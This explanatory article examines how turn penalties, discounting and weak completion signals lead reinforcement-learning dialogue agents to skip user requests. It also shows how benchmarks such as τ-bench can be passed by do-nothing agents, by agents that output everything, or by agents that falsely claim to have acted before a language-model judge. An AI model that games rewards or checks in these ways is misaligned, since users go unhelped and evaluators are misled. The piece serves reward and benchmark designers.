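# Why Reinforcement-Learning Dialogue Agents Learn to Skip User Requests: Completion Signals, Turn Penalties and Reward Design

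## What does a dialogue policy do, and how is it rewarded?

A task-oriented dialogue system is a computer program that helps a person complete a specific task through conversation, such as booking a table, finding a train or checking email over the phone. Its dialogue policy is the part that chooses what to do next, based on the conversation so far. Since the late 1990s, researchers have trained dialogue policies by reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives a number (the reward) after each one, and gradually learns to favor actions that lead to more total reward. The usual reward for a dialogue policy adds points for completing the user's task and subtracts a little for every turn. Under some versions of this reward, a policy can score higher by ending the conversation before it has answered all of the user's questions.

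For example, a user might want a table at a cheap restaurant in the centre of town, and also want the restaurant's phone number and address.

*A Survey on Recent Advances and Challenges in Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Kwan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "pipeline" for a modular design with four components. The first turns the user's sentence into a structured record. The second keeps a running summary of the conversation, called the state. The third, the policy, reads the state rather than the user's words and picks an action. The last turns that action into a sentence.

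The actions are dialogue acts, which are labels for what an utterance does. Five would be enough for the restaurant task: *inform* gives the user a piece of information, *request* asks the user for one, *book* makes the reservation, *no-offer* reports that nothing matches, and *bye* ends the conversation. The system uses *request* to ask about the user's wishes, such as which part of town, while a request, without italics, is something the user asks the system for. Real inventories are larger. *A Benchmarking Environment for Reinforcement Learning Based Task Oriented Dialogue Management* (Casanueva, Budzianowski and colleagues, 2017) describes a benchmark, built on the PyDial toolkit, that has five general actions, including *bye* and one for giving the information the user asked for. It also has three actions for each slot, which is a field such as price or area.

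*Guided Dialog Policy Learning* (Takanobu, Zhu and Huang, 2019) counts one utterance from each side as a turn. By that count, a conversation that completes the restaurant task could take six turns. The user asks for somewhere cheap, and the system uses *request* to find out the area. The user names the centre, and the system uses *inform* to give the name of a restaurant. The user asks for a table, and the system chooses *book*. In the fourth and fifth turns, the system uses *inform* to give the phone number and then the address. The sixth turn is *bye*.

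At each turn, the policy receives the state and chooses an action. It then receives a reward and a new state, which depends on how the user responded. In the system that Takanobu and colleagues trained, the state holds the user's latest act, the system's previous act, what the user has specified and asked for so far, and the number of matching database entries. Speech recognisers make mistakes, so Casanueva and colleagues give the policy a probability distribution over possible states. This lets it act when the user probably asked for the centre but possibly the north.

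Training tries to raise the return, the sum of the rewards over the whole conversation:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the first turn, r₁ the reward at the second, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The PyDial benchmark uses γ = 0.99, so a reward of 20 at the 25th turn counts as 15.7. *Deep Dyna-Q* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2018) used γ = 0.95 for a system selling movie tickets, so a reward of 80 counts as 62 at the policy's sixth action and only 30 at its twentieth. A discount factor therefore favours quick success even without a penalty for each turn.

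Some learning algorithms estimate the expected return of each action in each state, then take the action with the highest estimate. Others adjust the probabilities of the actions directly.

### The user's goal and the program that plays the user

Rewarding task completion requires a record of the task. Researchers call this record the user goal, and it has two parts. Constraints are the conditions the user sets on the result, which here are cheap and in the centre. Requests are the information the user wants, which here is the phone number and the address. Peng and colleagues write the goal as G = (C, R), where C is the constraints and R is the requests, and draw a new goal at random for every conversation.

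Designers can choose whether to treat the booking itself as one of the user's requests. *Guided Dialog Policy Learning* checks bookings separately from requested information. *A User Simulator for Task-Completion Dialogues* (2016) describes a program that includes the movie ticket among the requests in every goal, along with items such as the start time.

Real users do not provide a goal in this form, and they are too slow and expensive to train on. Casanueva and colleagues trained each algorithm ten times on each of 18 tasks and took their main measurements after 4,000 conversations per run, which comes to 720,000 conversations per algorithm. Almost all such training therefore uses a user simulator, a program that plays a user with a goal.

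The most common kind of user simulator works from an agenda, a stack of things the simulated user still has to say. *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) gives the example of a user looking for a central bar that serves beer. The agenda starts with three *inform* acts for the constraints (bar, beer, central), followed by three *request* acts for the name, address and phone number, and ends with *bye*. Once the simulated user has mentioned the bar and the beer, the simulator removes those two entries from the top of the stack. As the system supplies values, the simulator fills in the matching requests.

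For the restaurant task, the simulated user's starting agenda would be to ask for a cheap restaurant in the centre, then for the booking, phone number and address, and then to say *bye*. The policy has no access to this agenda and must infer the goal from what the simulated user says.

Simulators vary in how predictable they are. The PyDial benchmark's simulator has 26 parameters, such as how often the user repeats or confirms something, and draws new values for each conversation. Casanueva and colleagues also created "unfriendly" simulated users who volunteer hardly any extra information. Other simulators are neural networks that learn to imitate the user's side of recorded conversations. None of them behaves quite like a person, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that a simulator's biases inevitably affect a policy trained with it.

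The simulator often also checks whether the conversation met the user's goal, since it stores that goal. In the movie-ticket experiments, it supplies both the user's replies and the reward at the end. The completion signal is whatever a training set-up uses to decide that the goal was met.

### Four ways to score a conversation

The success rate is the share of conversations that the completion signal counts as successful. Papers on dialogue policies usually report it first. Takanobu and colleagues break it into parts.

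Inform recall is the share of the requested information that the system gave. A system could maximize recall by reciting everything in the database entry, so the evaluation also includes precision, the share of the information given that the user had asked for. Inform F1 combines the two as 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall, and is high only if both are high. The match rate covers the other half of the goal. It is the share of bookings that satisfy all the user's constraints, and a missing booking scores zero. A conversation counts as a success only if recall and match rate are both 1.

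These numbers can be far apart in the PyDial benchmark's Cambridge restaurant task. In the third row, the system recites nine facts because that is how many a user can ask for in this task.

| What the system does | Inform recall | Inform F1 | Match rate | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books a cheap central restaurant, gives phone number and address | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| Books the same restaurant, gives only the phone number | 0.5 | 0.67 | 1 | no |
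| Books the same restaurant, recites nine facts including both requested ones | 1 | 0.36 | 1 | yes |
| Books an expensive restaurant, gives its phone number and address | 1 | 1 | 0 | no |

The third conversation is a full success because success depends on recall, not F1. A policy that always behaved as in the second row would have a perfect match rate but a success rate of zero.

Averages over many conversations can hide some failures. Suppose that in 100 conversations, the system leaves out one of the two requested facts in 20 and books the wrong place in 20 others. Average recall is then 90% and the match rate is 80%. Both figures look good, but only 60 of the 100 users got the right booking and both facts.

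### The two standard rewards

Kwan and colleagues found that most of the work they surveyed used a hand-written reward function with a large positive reward for success, often a large penalty for failure, and a small penalty at each turn (the turn penalty) to encourage short conversations. Two versions with specific numbers recur.

The first comes from the PyDial benchmark. A conversation of T turns earns

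20 − T if it succeeds, and −T if it does not,

with a limit of 25 turns. The six-turn restaurant conversation earns 14. That length is realistic: on the benchmark's easiest restaurant task, with no speech errors, a hand-written policy succeeded every time and averaged a reward of 14.0, which works out at six turns per conversation. A success that takes more than 20 turns earns less than zero.

The second version ties the payments to the longest conversation allowed, L turns:

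+2L for success, −L for failure, and −1 for every turn.

*Composite Task-Completion Dialogue Policy Learning via Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2017) used this formula with L = 60 for travel planning. The *Deep Dyna-Q* experiments a year later set L = 40, which makes the reward 80 for success and −40 for failure. Takanobu and colleagues used the same values for the policies they trained on hand-written rewards. The six-turn restaurant conversation earns 74 with these values.

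The published results suggest that the turn penalty in *Deep Dyna-Q* is smaller than its formula implies. In the simulated test, the strongest agent succeeded in 83.56% of conversations, which should give an average reward of 60.27 before turn penalties. Its actual average was 54.89, about 5.4 lower, although its conversations averaged 12.77 turns. The other agents' results show the same pattern. These figures fit if the reported length counts each utterance by either side as a turn, while the policy is penalized once per exchange, except for the last one. On that reading, the total penalty for a conversation that reaches the 40-turn limit is about 19 points, not 40.

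The gap between success and failure is also much larger in the second version. With L = 40, it is 120 times the turn penalty, compared with 20 times in the PyDial reward. Papers often describe both as a reward for success with a small penalty per turn, but the second version's penalty is only one-sixth as large relative to that gap.

This reward scheme has many variants. In *Dialogue Learning with Human Teaching and Feedback*, Liu, Tür and colleagues (2018) gave a positive reward for success and zero for failure, still with a penalty at each step. Users' feedback at the end of the conversation determined whether it counted as a success.

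### Why turns cost anything

Long conversations take up people's time, but the shortest dialogue is not always the best one. ELVIS, an early system that gave people access to their email by telephone, could lead the user through a fixed series of questions or use a freer style. Reaching a particular message from a colleague took the user four utterances with the fixed questions and two in the freer style. The freer style also left more room for misunderstanding, so a designer could not choose between them on length alone.

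Kwan and colleagues credit Esther Levin, Roberto Pieraccini and Wieland Eckert with first treating the choice of dialogue actions as a reinforcement-learning problem, in 1997. That left open what the reward should be. The same year Walker, Litman and colleagues, in *PARADISE*, proposed a way to find out from users. They modelled the quality of a conversation as task success minus a set of costs:

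performance = α·N(κ) − Σ wᵢ·N(cᵢ)

In this formula, κ measures how well the information exchanged matches what the task required, corrected for chance agreement. Each cᵢ is a cost, such as the number of utterances, the elapsed time or the number of utterances spent repairing a misunderstanding. N puts these values on a common scale. The weights α and wᵢ come from a regression that estimates how much each factor contributed to users' reported satisfaction.

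The penalty for each turn was supposed to be measured, and the worked example in the paper suggests that it could be zero. Walker and colleagues made up data for 16 users of two train-timetable systems and ran the regression. Task success got a weight of 0.40 and repair utterances a weight of 0.78. The total number of utterances dropped out, partly because it was closely correlated with the number of repairs. Invented data can't show what real users mind, but the example does show that length and annoyance are separate quantities, and that a method that measures both can distinguish them.

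Walker (2000), in *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection*, then used a fitted function of this kind as the reward for training ELVIS on 219 conversations with 73 people. Walker had considered three simpler rewards and found each inadequate alone. Effort, such as time or the number of turns, depends too much on the system and the task. Satisfaction does not measure whether the user completed the task. Completion leaves out what the user had to put up with. For example, making people confirm every utterance does not necessarily raise completion but makes them less satisfied.

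Later work mostly kept the form of this function, success minus cost, but stopped fitting it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for On-line Dialogue State Tracking* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2020) defines the turn penalty as a negative constant and states the reason more openly than most: "The assumption here is that shorter dialogue is better." Walker and colleagues had warned against applying a fitted function to other systems or tasks without checking it. Researchers nevertheless used the same hand-set penalty of 1 per turn, without such a check, for travel planning in 2017, movie tickets in 2018 and a collection of conversations spanning seven domains in 2019.

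## When does ending a conversation early earn more than answering?

The policy can end a conversation at any point by outputting *bye*, which avoids further turn penalties. Whether this earns more reward than continuing depends on how likely the policy is to succeed and how many turns success would take.

Let S be the reward for success, F the size of the penalty for failure, and c the turn penalty. Suppose the user's goal is still unmet, and that finishing would take n more turns than ending now and would work with probability p. The turns so far cost the same either way, so they drop out of the comparison. Ending now earns −F. Continuing earns, on average,

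pS − (1 − p)F − cn

Continuing is better if this is more than −F. Adding F to both sides gives the condition

p(S + F) > cn

The left side is the chance of success times the difference between the rewards for success and failure. The right side is the total penalty for the remaining turns. S and F affect the decision only through their sum, so rewards of 120 for success and 0 for failure lead to the same choice as rewards of 80 and −40.

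Suppose a restaurant system is talking to someone on a bad phone line. It needs eight more turns and has a 30% chance of getting everything right. Under the PyDial reward (20 for success, 0 for failure, −1 per turn), continuing adds an expected 0.3 × 20 = 6 points but loses 8 in turn penalties, so the policy should hang up. Under the 80/−40 reward, success earns 120 points more than failure, so continuing adds an expected 0.3 × 120 = 36 points for the same 8-point penalty, and the policy should keep trying.

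Other researchers have chosen quite different reward values. *End-to-End Optimization of Task-Oriented Dialogue Model with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) gives 15 for success and nothing for failure. *BBQ-Networks* (Lipton, Li and colleagues, 2017) gives 40 for success and −10 for failure at selling movie tickets. In *Towards End-to-End Reinforcement Learning of Dialogue Agents for Information Access* (2016), a system that looks up database entries for a user earns 2 if the right entry tops its list, less if the entry is lower down, and −1 for failure, with a turn penalty of 0.1. The last column below shows how likely success must be for eight more turns to be worth taking.

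| Reward used by | Success | Failure | Each turn | (S + F)/c | Lowest p worth eight turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *End-to-End Optimization of Task-Oriented Dialogue Model with Deep Reinforcement Learning* | 15 | 0 | −1 | 15 | 53% |
| Casanueva and colleagues (PyDial) | 20 | 0 | −1 | 20 | 40% |
| *Towards End-to-End Reinforcement Learning of Dialogue Agents for Information Access* | up to 2 | −1 | −0.1 | 30 | 27% |
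| Lipton and colleagues | 40 | −10 | −1 | 50 | 16% |
| Takanobu and colleagues | 80 | −40 | −1 | 120 | 7% |

Designers sometimes want an agent to end a conversation early. Barzilay's *Dialogue Systems* (2004) works through a system that fills in a day and a month on a form, with penalties for asking a question, closing the conversation, and leaving a field wrong or empty. Suppose the penalty is 1 for each question and for closing, 4 for an empty field and 10 for a wrong one. Closing at once gives a total penalty of 1 + 2 × 4 = 9. If the speech recogniser gets each field wrong 40% of the time, asking for the whole date in one question and then closing has an expected penalty of 2 + 2 × 0.4 × 10 = 10, and asking two separate questions has one of 11. The best strategy is therefore to close without asking anything. If the error rate is 20%, the single question is best, with an expected penalty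 of 6. Closing early is fine as long as the penalties reflect what matters to the user, since an empty form may be better than a wrong one.

### When the completion signal misses a request

The condition above assumes that ending now counts as a failure. More generally, ending now might count as a success with probability p₀, and continuing might raise that to p₁. Continuing then pays if

(p₁ − p₀)(S + F) > cn

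Now suppose the system has booked the restaurant and the user still wants the phone number. If the completion signal depends only on the booking, the conversation already counts as a success. Then p₁ − p₀ is zero, so the whole left side is zero, even if S is raised from 20 to 20,000. Answering adds a turn penalty and no reward, so the best policy is to skip the request.

Some published descriptions of completion signals leave out the user's requests. In *End-to-End Task-Completion Neural Dialogue Systems*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2017) describe a test of whether the system booked a movie and whether that movie satisfies the user's constraints. *Microsoft Dialogue Challenge* (2018) gives the same two conditions.

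The comparison below shows the reward for the restaurant conversation under a signal that checks only the booking and under one that also checks both answers. The complete version of the conversation takes six turns.

| What the system does | Turns | PyDial reward, booking only | PyDial reward, everything | 80/−40 reward, booking only | 80/−40 reward, everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books, gives phone number and address | 6 | 14 | 14 | 74 | 74 |
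| Books, gives only the phone number | 5 | 15 | −5 | 75 | −45 |
| Books, gives neither | 4 | 16 | −4 | 76 | −44 |
| Says *bye* at once | 1 | −1 | −1 | −41 | −41 |

The policy gains a point for each request it leaves unanswered under the booking-only signal. But with the full check, if it skips either answer to save a turn, it loses 19 points under one reward and 119 under the other.

Under the full check, a conversation that ends with a correct booking but one missing answer scores lower than one the system ends immediately, because both count as failures and the first takes more turns. If a policy can't find the phone number, it therefore gains no reward by making the booking.

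Most real checks fall somewhere between these two. Suppose the signal catches a missing answer with probability q. If the policy skips the request, the conversation still passes with probability 1 − q. If the policy answers, it passes for certain. Answering a request that takes one turn therefore pays only if

q(S + F) > c

For answering to earn more than ending early, the check only has to catch more than 5% of missing answers under the PyDial reward, and less than 1% is enough under the 80/−40 reward. If a request takes four turns, perhaps because the recogniser keeps mishearing the user, the threshold under the PyDial reward rises to 20%.

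If the conversation may fail for other reasons, the check must catch more missing answers to make answering worthwhile. Let m be the probability that everything else in the conversation passes. Answering then raises the chance of success by only mq, and the condition becomes mq(S + F) > c. With the PyDial reward, a check that catches 10% of missing answers is enough when the booking is certainly right (an expected gain of 2 points against a loss of 1), but not when the booking has a 40% chance of being right (0.8 against 1). If the policy knows that it booked the wrong restaurant, m is zero and even a perfect check gives it no reason to answer, although the user may well have a greater need for the phone number then, to call the restaurant and cancel.

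False alarms also weaken the incentive to answer. If the signal rejects a share e of complete conversations, as a careless human rater might, answering raises the chance of success by q − e instead of q.

### Discounting and crowded turns

Because of discounting, an extra turn can lower the return even when the turn penalty is zero. If the completion signal ignores a request, the agent can collect the success reward S now, or answer first and collect γS one turn later, so answering lowers the return by (1 − γ)S. With the 80-point reward and γ = 0.95 that Peng and colleagues used for movie tickets, the loss is 4 points, four times the explicit turn penalty. In the PyDial benchmark it is only 0.2 points. A large success reward makes a policy more persistent when the goal is unmet, but it also increases the loss from answering a request that the completion signal ignores.

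This effect depends on the policy being able to end the conversation. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proves that when every episode has the same length and the reward comes only at the end, discounting doesn't change which policy is best, because it shrinks every outcome by the same factor. When episodes can stop early, a policy that succeeds sooner may score higher under discounting even if it succeeds no more often.

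Work on language-model agents describes the same pressure. *IterResearch* (2025) presents it as an advantage: with γ = 0.995, a research agent gets more credit for its early steps if it finds the answer in 5 steps than in 20, with no explicit penalty for length. *ProCredit* (2026) calls it a "length tax", because a turn that leaves the state of the task unchanged delays every later reward. Discounting shortened its agents' runs at all three levels of task difficulty. Answering a request that doesn't count toward the reward causes the same delay.

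But discounting alone gives a policy no reason to abandon an unfinished task. Without a turn penalty, continuing keeps some chance of a reward that ending now would give up. Discounting can even encourage stalling, because it also shrinks later penalties. With a failure penalty of 40 and γ = 0.95, delaying a certain failure by one turn reduces the discounted penalty by 2 points and adds a turn penalty of 1, so the policy scores higher by prolonging the conversation. With γ = 0.99, the reduction is only 0.4 points, and ending immediately scores higher.

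A system can also save turns by doing more in each one, because the usual penalty applies per turn, not per dialogue act. If the system can perform several acts at once, it can give the restaurant's phone number and address in the same turn as the booking. The conversation then takes four turns and earns 16 under the PyDial reward, as much as skipping both requests, and it also passes the full check. Most users would be happy with that. But the same reward also encourages the system to recite every fact in the database entry in case the user wants one, since success depends on recall and the extra facts add no penalty.

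Takanobu and colleagues think this happened to GP-MBCM, a system they tested that combines a separate policy for each domain. It averaged 2.99 turns per conversation and produced many dialogue acts, which they interpret as a way to avoid the turn penalty. Its inform F1 was 19% and its success rate was 28.9%. They blame the hand-written reward for putting too much weight on keeping conversations short.

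The published averages don't quite support that. Before discounting, GP-MBCM's results work out at about −8 points per conversation under the 80/−40 reward it was trained on. PPO, a standard learning algorithm trained on the same reward, took 9.83 turns, succeeded 59.1% of the time and earned about 21 points. GP-MBCM's short, crowded conversations lost about 7 fewer points to turn penalties than PPO's, but earned about 36 fewer because they succeeded less often. The turn penalty may have pushed GP-MBCM toward such conversations early in training, but the reward as a whole clearly favours PPO's longer ones.

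### Why the cause matters

A policy that leaves requests unanswered may therefore be doing what its reward favours, or training may have failed to find a better policy. To tell which, a designer can write out a complete conversation and a shortened one, then score both with the training reward, weighted by how often a competent system would succeed. If the shortened one scores higher, the reward is at fault. If it still scores higher after a large increase in S, with discounting turned off, the reward probably doesn't depend on whether requests are answered. If the complete conversation scores higher but the trained policy still stops early, the problem is in the learning.

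When the reward doesn't depend on whether the agent answers the user's requests, only changing the completion signal will help. Better learning algorithms and extra training make the problem worse, because the agent learns more reliably to end the conversation early.

When the reward includes requests but gives them too little weight, the designer can raise S or F, lower c, or make the check catch more skipped requests. In *Reward-Balancing for Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems using Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Ultes, Budzianowski and colleagues (2017) looked for the right balance between task success and dialogue length in six domains. They trained one policy per domain while randomly varying the weights on success and length, tested it at nine balances, and picked one by hand from the resulting curves. With the turn penalty fixed at 1, the success reward they chose ranged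 from 14 for Cambridge restaurants to 47 for laptops and San Francisco restaurants.

In the laptop domain, raising the success reward from the usual 20 to 47 increased the success rate from 44.6% to 54.6% and lengthened conversations from 7.5 turns to 8.7. This fits the inequality if some of the original policies were giving up, or making an offer too soon, because more turns weren't worth the penalty. In Cambridge restaurants, where the chosen reward was lower than 20, success fell from 88.8% to 86.2%. Ultes and colleagues measured overall success, not unanswered requests, so the results don't show which part of the goal the policies had been neglecting. The turn penalty also seems to have been only part of the problem with laptops, since hand-written rules in Casanueva and colleagues' benchmark succeeded 89.6% of the time under similar conditions, with the simulator corrupting 15% of the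 user's input.

A fixed failure penalty may also be too small for users who still have many unanswered requests. *Reward Function Design for Crowd Simulation via Reinforcement Learning* (2023) discusses simulated pedestrians who are penalized for the energy they use. If walking to the goal takes more energy than standing still until time runs out, the best policy is to stand still. One remedy in the paper is a final penalty equal to the energy needed to walk the remaining distance at the best speed. This penalty grows with the remaining distance, while a fixed F outweighs the energy penalty for walking to the goal only up to a certain distance. The equivalent in dialogue would be a penalty for each unanswered request.

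The remaining possibility is that the reward is right but learning still settles on a poor policy. This is easy to mistake for a badly set reward because p, the probability of success, depends on how good the policy is. In the PyDial laptop task with no speech errors, and with the rules that block unsuitable actions turned off, hand-written rules succeeded 97.0% of the time and earned 11.7 on average. The learning algorithm A2C succeeded 26.8% of the time after 4,000 conversations and earned −5.0 on average, losing about ten points to turn penalties and gaining about five from successes. Saying *bye* on the first turn of every conversation would have earned −1, four points more than A2C did. The reward therefore strongly favours continuing the conversation, but only for a policy that already succeeds often.

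The problem is worse for a policy that has never succeeded. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of small tests for learning algorithms, includes a pair of environments in which an agent can either move back and forth between two states until time runs out or enter a final state and stop. The agent should stay as long as possible in the environment where every step earns +1, and leave at once in the one where every step earns −1. For a dialogue policy with no successes in its training data, the task looks like the second environment, because the data contain only turn penalties and failures, and the shortest failures received the smallest total penalty.

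Successes can be extremely rare early in training. *Show Us the Way* (2020) points out that a learner may need many random actions to find even a few high-return conversations, and that this is even harder when feedback arrives only at the end. In Lipton and colleagues' movie-ticket task, which has 39 possible actions at each turn, a learner that explored at random never succeeded in thousands of conversations.

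Their remedy was to fill the learner's memory before training with 100 conversations from a simple rule-based system that succeeded only 18.3% of the time. They left the reward unchanged. Without these examples, none of their methods achieved any successes, though even one successful example could be enough for learning to begin. With them, their best method reached a success rate of about 50% and a standard one about 27%. With 1,000 examples instead of 100, the system learned quickly but ended up performing worse.

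Giving feedback earlier can also help. Takanobu and colleagues compared two versions of a system that learned its reward from human conversations. The version that received the reward turn by turn had a success rate of 86.5%, compared with 76.4% for the version that received the whole sum at the last turn. Potential-based shaping, which adds rewards along the way without changing which policy is best, is also meant to address the problem of delayed rewards.

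A remedy for slow learning can again make stopping early more rewarding than finishing. In *Goal-oriented Dialogue Policy Learning from Failures*, Lu, Zhang and Chen (2018) cut failed conversations off at a point where the system had achieved part of the user's goal, and added them to the training data as successes on a smaller goal. If a user wanted the name and start time of an action movie showing today, the system could still learn from a conversation that got everything right except the start time. But these examples also reward the system for conversations that stop before the user's full goal is met. To discourage this, Lu and colleagues gave partial goals a smaller reward than complete ones, but the difference may be too small to outweigh the turn penalty. If a complete conversation earns 80, a partial one earns 78 and each extra turn loses 1 point, a policy that needs three more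 turns to finish does better by stopping, even if it is certain to succeed.

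## How does training decide that the user's goal was met?

How strongly a reward discourages skipped requests depends on q, the probability that the completion signal catches a missing answer. A simulator stores the user's goal and can compare the conversation with it. A company that serves real customers has no record of their goals, so it relies on something easier to observe, such as a rating, a database change or a customer who stops writing.

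| Completion signal | Evidence it uses | Unanswered requests it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Stored-goal check | The simulator's list of constraints and requests | Requests that the designer left out of the check |
| Goodbye | The user's last message | Anything the user forgot or gave up on |
| Hand-written rule | Events in the log, such as a booking or a click | Any request with no event of its own |
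| User rating | The user's answer to a question at the end | Forgotten requests, and any that a careless user overlooks |
| Trained success predictor | Measurements of the conversation | Failures that resemble earlier successes |
| Database comparison | The records at the end of the conversation | Questions that need only a spoken or written answer |
| Language-model judge | The transcript and a list of criteria | Requests missing from the criteria, and false claims of having acted |

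### Stored goals, goodbyes and rules

A stored-goal check can cover every request if the designer includes them all. It works less well with people, who don't always follow the goal they were given. *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Su, Gašić and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which a paid user was asked to find an expensive English restaurant and get its phone number and address. The user got a restaurant and a phone number, then said goodbye without asking for the address. The stored-goal check counts this as a failure, but the user rated it a success.

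The check penalizes the system because the user forgot to ask for the address, even though the system answered everything the user did ask. Training on many such conversations would encourage a policy to over-answer by giving the address every time, even when the user hasn't asked for it.

The same conversation would pass if the completion signal were the user's goodbye. A goodbye from an agenda-based simulator is good evidence that the goal was met, unless the simulator quits early. A person may say goodbye because they are satisfied, have forgotten something or are impatient. The policy's own *bye* is no evidence, because the policy chooses when to output it.

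Hand-written rules check for particular events instead. Li and colleagues' movie-booking test is one such rule. Zendesk, which sells customer-service software, used others in its 2024 pricing rules for chatbots. A conversation could count as resolved if the customer reached the last step of a scripted answer or, in some set-ups, clicked on a suggested help article. But a customer could open an article that didn't answer their question.

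### Asking the user, but not every time

User ratings don't require a stored goal. Su and colleagues tested them on a telephone system for finding restaurants in Cambridge, using paid users, each with a task to complete. At the end of each call, the system asked, "Did you find all the information you were looking for?"

The ratings were unreliable because users rated carelessly and forgot parts of their task, especially asking for all the information it required. Outside an experiment, many people also won't stay on the line to give a rating.

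An earlier remedy was to train only on conversations where the rating and the stored-goal check agreed. This works only when the goal is known. In this experiment, it took about 700 conversations to get 500 usable ones. It also discards conversations like the one with the missing address, so the policy learns nothing from them.

Su and colleagues instead trained a success predictor alongside the policy and asked for a rating only when the predictor was unsure. It worked in four steps:

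1. The system described each turn with 74 numbers, covering what the user probably meant, the system's reply and how far the conversation had gone.
2. A neural network compressed the whole conversation into 64 numbers. The researchers had trained it on 8,565 recorded conversations to reconstruct its own input, which required no ratings.
3. A Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates its own uncertainty, compared the result with conversations that users had already rated. It then estimated the probability of success, allowing for some ratings being wrong.
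4. If the probability was between 0.15 and 0.85, the system asked the user. Otherwise it trusted the prediction. It asked more often during the first 50 conversations.

The researchers used the PyDial benchmark's reward formula. They trained three policies with each of four completion signals and compared how often users rated the conversations as successes.

| Completion signal | Rated successful, conversations 400–500 | Rated successful, conversations 500–850 |
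|---|---|---|
| Rating, used only when the stored-goal check agreed | 85.0% | not tested |
| Predictor trained on 1,000 simulated conversations | 89.0% | not tested |
| Rating, every time | 90.7% | 87.1% |
| Predictor that asks when unsure | 91.7% | 90.9% |

The last three signals did not differ significantly at first, but over the longer run the predictor that requested a rating when its prediction was uncertain did significantly better than constant ratings. It requested a rating in only 454 of 2,550 conversations (18%).

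It was poor at recognizing failures. In the 2,096 conversations where it used its own prediction, it identified only 52% of the 204 that users rated as failures. The other 98 or so received the full reward for success.

A q of 0.52 would still be far above the 5% threshold for a one-turn request. But skipped requests may be harder to detect than other failures. A conversation with one answer missing looks like a short, complete one, and Su and colleagues found that successful conversations tended to be short. Their results also can't show how often users forgot to ask for something and never got it, because users rated those conversations as successes.

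### Comparing databases

Many agents built on language models call software tools that change a database, so a benchmark can score them by comparing the final database with the correct one. τ-bench, which the company Sierra released in June 2024, does this for airline and retail customer service, with a language model playing the customer. For some tasks, the agent's messages must also contain a particular piece of text.

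This method can miss any request that doesn't require a change to the database. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, demonstrated the problem with two trivial agents. One returned an empty response and stopped, and it passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. The other output all the data it had and passed 40% and 9.6%, respectively. On the airline tasks, both scored higher than an agent based on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, which had passed 35%.

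The do-nothing agent passed because some customers ask for things that the rules forbid. For example, a customer might want to cancel a flight and get a refund on a non-refundable ticket. The agent should look up the booking, see that the ticket is non-refundable and tell the customer. The correct final database is then the same as the initial one, and the task doesn't require the agent's replies to contain any particular text, so an agent that ignores the customer gets the same score as one that explains the refusal.

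The agent that output everything gained a little more because 2% of airline tasks and 3.6% of retail tasks check for text copied from the database. The scoring checks only whether that text appears somewhere in the output, so extra material is not penalized. A success measure based on inform recall has the same weakness.

If the airline score were used as a training reward, it could favor silence even without a turn penalty. An agent that succeeds on 35% of tasks would score higher by ending every conversation immediately. A more capable agent would do better by helping with the tasks where ending immediately fails, but it would still gain nothing from explaining a refusal.

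Zhu and colleagues turned such findings into a checklist for benchmark designers. Several items apply here:

- The correct final state should be complex enough that trivial actions can't produce it.
- The required text should be hard to guess, and listing every possible answer shouldn't pass.
- Designers should measure how accurate and consistent a language-model judge is, and how well it agrees with people.
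- Published results should include the scores of trivial agents.

Only one of the ten benchmarks assessed, GAIA, met the last requirement, by reporting results for a search engine. The first requirement can't be met when the agent should refuse the request, because the database should stay unchanged. For those tasks, the designer also has to check the agent's message to the customer.

Some of τ-bench's answer keys were also wrong. Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SABER*, reviewed every airline and retail task by hand and released a corrected version, τ-Bench Verified. In three of the corrected airline tasks, the customer should have received a cancellation, a changed itinerary or a new ticket, but the original key was empty. The benchmark would therefore have passed an agent that ignored these customers and failed one that helped them.

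Correcting a key can also let an agent pass by doing nothing. In another airline task, the original key included giving the customer a $150 certificate for a delayed flight, which the rules didn't allow. The corrected key contains only two look-ups, which don't change the database, so an agent that did nothing would pass this task if only the database were checked.

Princeton's *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, original)* lists 24 of the 50 airline tasks as having known faults in their grading or instructions.

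Later versions fixed some of this. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added telecom tasks in which the customer's phone has one or more faults, such as airplane mode being on. The program that builds the tasks checks that each one stays unsolved until every repair is made. The score depends on the final state, for example whether the phone has service. An agent therefore fails if it does nothing or fixes only two of three faults.

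τ²-bench kept the old airline and retail tasks, and Cuadron and colleagues found that their errors remained. In March 2026, Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* included corrections from Amazon's audit and other contributors, along with stricter scoring. Its new banking tasks still measure success by changes to the database. The announcement doesn't report how a do-nothing agent scores on the corrected tasks.

### Language models as judges

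A language model can grade the whole conversation, so it could detect an unanswered question even when the task should leave the database unchanged. *Tau2*, the version of τ²-bench in the UK government library Inspect Evals, uses a grading model for the airline tasks. To pass, the agent must make the right tool calls, and the grading model must judge that the agent met goals written in ordinary language. A benchmark's completion signal can therefore depend on which implementation a developer uses.

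A judge can still accept an empty reply as correct. WebArena, a benchmark for agents that use websites, includes some tasks whose correct answer is "N/A", and Zhu and colleagues found that its judge accepted empty replies to these tasks.

False claims can also mislead judges. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 to check whether simulated telecom customers had followed their instructions, then compared its verdicts with the log of the customers' actions. In 54 of 658 conversations, the simulated customer had skipped a required action on the phone. The judge found no fault in 23 of those 54. In one conversation, a simulated customer said it was turning off airplane mode but never did.

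This experiment graded simulated customers rather than agents, but an agent that falsely claims to have made a booking could mislead a judge in the same way. The log is better evidence of whether an action happened, while a judge is more useful for requests that need an answer in words.

### Simulated users who leave too soon

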